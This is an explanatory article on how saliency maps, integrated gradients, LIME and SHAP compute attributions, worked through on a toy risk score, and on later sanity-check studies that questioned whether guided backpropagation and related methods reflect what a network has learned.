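# Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP: how explainable AI's standard methods entered the textbooks and what later tests found

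## What are saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, and how do they work?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to account for why a model made a given prediction, such as why it scored a loan applicant as a bad risk or which part of a scan led it to report a tumour. Between about 2016 and 2021, saliency maps, LIME and SHAP became the field's standard tools, and surveys, textbooks, university courses and software packages have included them ever since. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 20* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, treats all three as answers to one problem. Other researchers tested the methods and found faults in them. A textbook published before such tests teaches students to rely on methods nobody has properly checked, when a later one could also teach their known failures. The dates therefore help to answer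 whether researchers codified explainable AI (fixed its methods as standard content) before the field was stable, and when a young field should write its first textbook.

### Terms and a small example

A black box is a model whose workings are too complicated for people to follow, or whose owner keeps them secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because they are so complicated. Bau's course notes *Salience Maps* (2024) date the problem to 2012, when the network AlexNet won a contest at recognising objects in photographs. Such networks run long computations that are hard to trace, starting from single pixels that mean little on their own.

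A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model's prediction without changing the model. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule list, whose calculation people can follow. Some post-hoc methods, including LIME and the general version of SHAP, need only the model's inputs and outputs. Christoph Molnar calls these methods model-agnostic in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Most saliency maps need access to the inside of the network.

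All three kinds of method produce attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input feature mattered to one prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write the attribution for an input x with n features as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ). They define it relative to a baseline x′, the reference input against which the method compares the prediction. They argue that people who blame a cause tacitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. For photographs, they use an all-black image. Other methods use a set of reference inputs, and the plain gradient, described below, uses no baseline.

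Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that a perfectly faithful explanation of a deep network would be a full description of it, which nobody could read. They conclude that there is a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, so every method here is a compromise between the two.

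A simple example is a lender's risk score, f = 2a + 3ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has missed payments, b is 1 if the applicant has large debts, and each is otherwise 0. An applicant with only missed payments scores 2, one with only large debts scores 0, and one with both scores 5. The applicant to be explained has both, so a = b = 1, and the baseline is an applicant with neither, for whom f = 0. The term 2a belongs to a, but 3ab depends on both inputs, and the methods differ in how much of it they credit to each.

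### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, in the form of a picture of which pixels mattered. An image classifier computes a score for every class on its list and picks the class with the highest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the easiest case. If the score S for the class "dog" were a linear function of the image I, say S(I) = w·I + b, then the size of each weight in w would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

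w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I = I₀

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all these derivatives in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, so they kept the largest value. A pixel is bright in the finished map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. For the risk score, the derivative with respect to a is 2 + 3b = 5 and the derivative with respect to b is 3a = 3, so the plain gradient is (5, 3).

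Simonyan and colleagues promised that such pixels would tend to lie on the object. They supported this with an entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has to draw a box around each object. They kept the brightest part of the saliency map, extended it to neighbouring regions of similar colour and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, whereas the winner had used object locations in training.

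A simple variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the input's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, and they found that it improved saliency maps substantially. In a linear model, it is exactly the amount that a feature adds to the total. Since both inputs to the risk score equal 1, gradient times input again gives (5, 3). Here the estimate happens to be exact for each input separately, since the score falls by 5 without missed payments and by 3 without large debts. But the two numbers add up to 8, more than the whole score, because the 3 points from the joint term count in full for both inputs.

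Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats rectified linear units (ReLUs) on the backward pass. Most networks use these units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero on the forward pass. Suppose three units had forward activations (2, 0, 3), and the gradient arriving from the layer above is (−1, 4, 0.5). The plain gradient passes a value back only where the unit was active, so the 4 becomes zero and the result is (−1, 0, 0.5). Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, so it passes back (0, 0, 0.5).

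In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues arrived at this rule by combining the plain gradient with an older technique, the deconvolutional network. That technique drops negative gradients but ignores the forward activations, and would return (0, 4, 0.5). A negative gradient belongs to a unit whose activity lowers the score, so removing it leaves only the supporting evidence. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. The benefit they claimed was sharper pictures than earlier methods produced. The rule does not change the result for the risk score, which contains no ReLU.

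Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative swings sharply over very small distances. To show it, they moved in tiny steps between two images that no person could tell apart. The classifier stayed correct all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map M, repeat this n times and average:

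SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. (For the risk score, the average is again (5, 3), because the derivatives 2 + 3b and 3a are linear and the noise cancels out.) Among 200 randomly chosen images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye, as others had before them, because there is no ground truth for what a map should show. They also conjectured that the smoothed map might better reflect how the network classifies.

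Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers turn an image into a stack of feature maps: coarse grids of numbers, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last such layer, on the reasoning that its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position in the image. For each feature map Aᵏ they average the derivatives of the class score y over the Z cells of the grid, which gives the map a weight αₖ. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

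αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ, summed over the cells of the grid

Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σ αₖAᵏ ), summed over the feature maps

Suppose a grid has only a left and a right cell, and two feature maps have activations (4, 0) and (1, 3). If their weights are 0.5 and −1, the left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1 and the right cell gets −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the heat map highlights only the left cell. Selvaraju and colleagues studied networks with a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged the heat map to cover the photograph. Because the enlarged map is blurry, they also multiplied it pixel by pixel by a guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM does not apply to the risk score, which has no convolutional layer.

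Their promises went well beyond sharper pictures. Grad-CAM was to make networks transparent, to be more faithful than earlier methods and to help users place the right amount of trust in a model. They supported each claim with an experiment:

- They showed 43 online workers visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which one the picture depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.
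- To measure faithfulness, they covered patches of an image, recorded how far the score dropped, and compared the drops with the maps. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.
- They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from its maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. After they had added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

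### Integrated gradients and completeness

A gradient describes the model only very close to the input, where the function can be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. They therefore propose two axioms for any attribution method. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different predictions. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers are built differently.

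Integrated gradients meets both axioms by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the risk score, the line runs through the points a = b = α as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this line, the derivative with respect to a is 2 + 3α, which integrates to 3.5, and the derivative with respect to b is 3α, which integrates to 1.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives (3.5, 1.5). The value for a is the 2 points from a alone plus half of the joint 3 points, and the value for b is the other half.

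These two numbers add up to 5, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The plain gradient lacks it, since its total is 8. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as clearly desirable when the size of the output matters and not just the top label, for instance in a model that sets insurance premiums. The sum depends on the chosen baseline. If the baseline were an applicant who had missed payments but no large debts, whose score is 2, b would receive all of the remaining 3 points and a would receive none.

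In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up and to use more points if they don't. For the risk score, 20 points give attributions of about (3.58, 1.58), which total 5.15, while 300 points give a total of 5.01.

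Other paths from the baseline to the input also yield complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues favored the straight line, arguing that it alone treats interchangeable inputs alike. They borrowed much of the mathematics from economists' work on sharing the costs of a joint project. Other researchers found counterexamples to their original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

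Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as a method with a strong theoretical justification that developers could use for debugging, and one of their applications supports that use. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This happened because the network's design made all atoms of the same type and with the same bonds contribute identically. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the attributions concentrated on what seemed to be lesions.

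### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work for any classifier, including ones that nobody had yet invented, so they could not rely on gradients. Their idea was to imitate the black box near one input with a model simple enough to read. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that are either on or off. For a text the parts are its words; for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
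2. Create variations of the input by switching parts off at random. A missing word drops out of the text and a missing patch turns grey.
3. Run the black box f on every variation z and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear function g to the recorded outputs, so that close variations count for more than distant ones, and read off its coefficients as the attribution.

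Formally, LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the on/off version of z and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to cap the number of features in the explanation, commonly at ten or fewer. The standard they set was local fidelity: g has to match the black box near the input in question and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

The risk score has only four on/off inputs, so we don't need to sample. We choose σ so that the exponential formula halves the weight for each feature that is off.

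| a | b | Risk score f | Weight | LIME's linear fit g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1.33 |

The best-fitting function is g = −4/3 + 4a + 2b, so LIME's attribution is (4, 2). (Ribeiro and colleagues write g without a constant term, which would give (3.2, 1.2) here; later accounts of LIME include the constant.) The coefficients add up to 6 and the fitted value for the applicant is 4.67, while the true score is 5. LIME finds the best overall fit to the four rows and does not require completeness.

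Ribeiro and colleagues said LIME would explain any classifier faithfully and help people decide when to trust one. To test faithfulness, they used models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. To show how LIME could inform trust, they used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier was right only 57.3% of the time on web pages about the two subjects.

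In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed model. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy patches, three students still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small.

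### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP's central formula comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. His method adds the players one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in winnings, and averages these credits over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the players are the model's features and the winnings are its prediction. If feature a is added first, the risk score rises from 0 to 2, and adding feature b raises it by another 3. If feature b is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding feature a then raises it by 5. The average for a is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and the average for b is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

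Written out for M features, with v(S) for the value of a set S of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The formula doesn't specify what a model predicts when only some of its features are known, and most models need all of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. They named their method SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". When no features are known, v(S) is the average prediction, and the SHAP values add up to the difference between that average and the prediction being explained. The calculation for the risk score used a single baseline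 instead of an average. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument was that several existing methods, including LIME, shared one form. Each explains a prediction as the sum of a constant and a numerical attribution for each feature that is present. They listed three properties such an explanation should have. Local accuracy means that the constant and the attributions add up to the prediction, which is completeness with the average prediction as the baseline. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not fall. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

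The theorem also gave them a way to compute the values. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear fit, returns Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and the weight of an on/off input with k features on is

(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

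Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. They call this version Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the fit must exactly match the prediction and the baseline prediction. For the risk score, the remaining two rows of the table each get a weight of 1/2. The best fit then has a constant of 0 and coefficients of 3.5 and 1.5, compared with 4 and 2 under LIME's weights. With more features, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the on/off inputs. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

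Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the risk score, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number and alone determines the output, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley values instead change the features one at a time and average over both orders. The output rises only when the second feature is changed, so each feature gets 1/2. Both attributions add up to the total change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of them.

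Besides presenting the theorem, Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP matched human intuition better than rival methods did. They asked online workers to divide credit among three men who were paid according to the highest score any of them got on a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and $0. In this task, with 52 participants, and a similar one about symptoms of illness, with 30, the workers' most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that there was strong reason to use SHAP values in all methods of this additive form.

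## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Before 2018, researchers judged saliency maps mainly by looking at them, as Smilkov and colleagues did with SmoothGrad. A program can trace the outline of a dog without using the classifier being explained, so a map that shows this outline can look like a good explanation of the prediction "dog" without revealing anything about how the classifier works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed.

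### The two randomization tests

A network's weights hold what it has learned. In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers and computed a new map for the same image. A map that stays the same does not depend on the learned weights, so it cannot help anyone find faults in them. In the cascading version, they reset the output layer first and then worked down towards the image. They also tried resetting one layer at a time while keeping the others intact. They reset their largest network, Inception v3, in 17 stages. Its top five guesses include the right label for 93.9% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

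In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large network can memorise such labels. They trained networks on shuffled MNIST and Fashion MNIST labels until the networks matched more than 95% of them, although the networks did no better than chance on new images. They then compared the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels. They illustrated the reasoning with CT scans that had been assigned random diagnoses. If the explanations were the same for a network trained on those diagnoses as for one trained on the real ones, they could not have shown anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

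They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- The rank correlation of the absolute scores ignores signs, so a pixel that scores +5 in one map and −5 in the other counts as agreement.
- The rank correlation of the signed scores treats the same pixel as a disagreement.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, using the average, spread and covariance of their values.
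- The last measure correlates histograms of gradients (HOGs), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four values were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value meant real similarity.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the cascading test, their maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers the researchers had reset. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction, and a reader could easily have found them plausible. Adebayo and colleagues also tested the methods on a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation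 produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird in the photograph after several stages of resetting Inception v3, and the correlation of their absolute scores with the original ones stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The same pixels stood out as before, but whether they counted for or against the prediction was now random, a change that is invisible in a map showing only the size of the scores.

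### Why an untrained network can outline the object

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness and needs no training data or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that had failed. The researchers warned of confirmation bias, since a person who knows that the prediction was "bird" will readily take a bird's outline for the reason.

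They used a single-layer network to trace the edges in the maps to the structure of convolutional networks. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. In an even region, the ReLU is active at every position or at none, so all pixels get the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the derivative.

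A filter can highlight edges in a saliency map without being trained to find them. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and each unit takes two neighbouring pixels and computes twice the right one minus the left one. The five results are 3, 3, −1, 1 and 1, so the ReLU switches off only the middle unit. The derivatives of the summed outputs with respect to the four inner pixels are then 1, 2, −1 and 1. The two pixels at the edge get 2 and −1, while the inner pixels on either side both get 1, even though one is bright and the other dark.

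Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and many filters. They proved that its guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The plain gradient of the same network gives random noise.

Guided backpropagation can recover the image from a random network because a filter is active only if its weights point roughly the same way as the image patch beneath it. If the patch is (1, 0) and the random filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first two are active, and their average is (1, 0), the same as the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the active filters that lower the class score. In a random network these are a random half of the active filters, so with many filters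 the average of the rest still points along the patch. The plain gradient subtracts that half instead of dropping it, so the two halves cancel and leave noise. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1 for colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels.

This theorem covers only random networks, but Nie and colleagues saw related behaviour in a trained one, VGG-16. They gave it a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the top class and several arbitrary ones. The plain gradient maps differed greatly between classes, while the guided backpropagation maps were almost the same. They concluded that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image and is in principle unrelated to the network's decision.

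A similar weakness affects some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that starts from the prediction and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Certain versions pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices without negative entries. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved that such a chain converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. For example, multiplying together four copies of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) gives a matrix with columns (34, 21) and (21, 13), which are the maps for the first and second class. After rescaling, the two maps are almost identical, because the ratios of their first entry to their second are 1.619 and 1.615.

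More recently, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, presented one theorem that covers both guided backpropagation and these versions of LRP. These methods all filter out negative terms during the backward pass, and each filtering step brings the map closer to the input. Zheng and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than Nie and colleagues, proposing that such a map be read as the part of the input that the network uses rather than as a score for each pixel.

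### Signed scores change the verdict on integrated gradients

Adebayo and colleagues had first presented the weight test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They reported that explanations for networks with random weights were visually and quantitatively similar to those for trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note that examined only integrated gradients on MNIST and attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

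Black pixels inflated the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and the reset network. Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so with an all-black baseline every black pixel scores zero in any network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Sundararajan and Taly found that even two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the two networks' maps fell to about 0.4. It went no lower because both maps were still multiplied by the same image. Multiplying the images by two unrelated random lists gave a similar correlation, 0.424.

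The other choice was taking absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. Parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network's weights were reset. Completeness also held, so as the reset network's score for the digit collapsed, the sum of the attributions moved towards zero. Rescaling the picture to full brightness hides this change.

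Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown such methods to be untrustworthy. They did not claim to have shown that the methods are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues responded to their concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports both signed and unsigned correlations. As a result, the two groups no longer disagree much about the numbers. Integrated gradients attributions change when the model's weights change, but displaying the attributions without their signs hides the change.

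A linear model f(x) = w·x shows why the picture survives. The gradient is w, which turns into pure noise when the weights are random. Integrated gradients gives w × (x − baseline), the image multiplied by that noise, and the eye easily finds the image in it. (Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half, which is a slip, since the attributions would then add up to only half the change in the prediction.)

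Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this multiplier. They reset an Inception network in the cascading way and computed integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − baseline). Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their SSIM was about half as high. In BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, integrated gradients responded to the reset with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and when the scores are added up across the list, positive and negative ones cancel, so little of the input's structure survives. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the two versions, but they don't discuss the loss of completeness that comes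 with dropping the multiplier.

### Pictures with more than one object

Guided backpropagation also had defenders. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map of an untrained network may highlight it too. The two maps then agree because of the image rather than the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained model and the images on which the researchers compare the maps.

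Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere specific:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet pictures next to each other, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a given group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

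On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and the untrained network. On the tasks with two objects, the maps were also correct. When the image contained an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, which determined the label, while an untrained network's map covered both. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation because of the test. They based this on example images and gave no similarity scores.

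Their result can be reconciled with the theory. Nie and colleagues proved that a random network passes the whole image back. A network trained to ignore baboons has probably learned filters that respond less to baboons, so guided backpropagation would recover mostly the espresso. On this reading, which is close to that of Zheng and colleagues, the map can show which parts of an image get through a trained network. It still cannot show why the network chose one class over another, which is usually what someone debugging a classifier wants to know. When Nie and colleagues asked about a different class, the map of the cat barely changed.

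### Noise and leftover structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two kinds of test gave contradictory results. In the first, they blurred the 30 patches of an image that a map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the weight-randomization test, guided backpropagation did much worse than all three. Binder and colleagues attributed the contradiction to flaws in the weight-randomization test.

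The first reason is that noise scores well. SSIM multiplies a factor for brightness, which is at most 1, by

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. Let C₂ be 0.0009 and both variances 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 0.01, so the expression equals 1. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of 0, and it equals 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. A low SSIM after a reset counts as success, so a method that printed fresh random noise each time would get close to a perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration supports this point. They had compared gradient maps with noise to show that high values mean something, but their near-zero results also show that noise passes. Since the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, Binder and colleagues argued that the test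 favours gradient methods.

The second reason is that resetting the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact, because the layers below the reset still work as before. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the reset. Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer with a skip connection in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have stayed much the same.

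They proved a related result for networks without skip connections. When weights are random with a mean of zero, weak activations seldom outweigh strong ones. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and each strong input is five times as large as each weak one. If the strong inputs together contribute a positive amount, the weak ones together match or exceed it only about 6% of the time. The regions that strongly activated the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even after a reset. This limits how much a good map can change, though the theorem covers only a single unit.

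Binder and colleagues accepted that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, and they proposed using the test as a binary check of whether a reset has any effect on a map. They rejected ranking methods by the size of the effect. In the 2022 preprint of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they wrote of the test's "inadequacy" for ranking. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they warned more mildly that people can overinterpret the test if they treat it as a primary criterion.

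Most of these critics had helped to invent LRP, which does badly in the weight test, just as one of Adebayo's co-authors had helped to develop SmoothGrad. The mathematical argument about noise holds regardless of who benefits. The blurring experiment is weaker evidence, because blurring destroys edges and texture, so a method that mostly finds edges could do well without reflecting what the particular network uses. Binder and colleagues conceded that such tests rely on partly implausible images and that altering the images differently would give different results.

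### Metrics that contradict one another

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already examined tests of this second kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and made maps for its 10,000 test images. They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), and an edge detector as a control. They scored the maps with metrics that other researchers had proposed. One metric deletes the most important pixels first, which should make the network's confidence fall quickly, and another deletes the least important first, which should make it fall slowly. A third changes single pixels and correlates the effect of each change with the pixel's attribution.

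Tomsett and colleagues found that which method scored best depended on details that earlier researchers had often left unexplained. When they deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input came top if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came top if they used random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the order reversed. Gradient times input came last, and deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which has no access to the network, scored best. The edge detector did well partly because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little that a classifier needs.

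Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently poor rank had raised it. For SHAP maps, the single-pixel metric had a correlation of 0.00 with the metric that deletes the most important pixels first, though both are supposed to measure faithfulness.

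Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and presented the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reused two of their reliability tests and cautioned that even a reliable metric may measure the wrong thing. In the dispute over guided backpropagation, the method's good results under blurring therefore can't simply override its bad results in the weight test. Without a known correct map, there is no neutral way to decide between them.

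### Repaired tests and recent results

Some of the LRP researchers then tried to repair the weight test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), they average the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that had helped gradient methods. They also reset layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remain to preserve the original map. Gradient methods then did worse, and guided backpropagation scored about the same as before. But the widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

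Their other version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered a map is, using the entropy ξ of the histogram of its scores, and computes

(ξ after a full reset − ξ before) / ξ before

A map has an entropy near 0 if all its pixels score about the same, and an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, if its scores fall evenly into four bins. The entropy of a faithful map should rise when the network becomes more disordered. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

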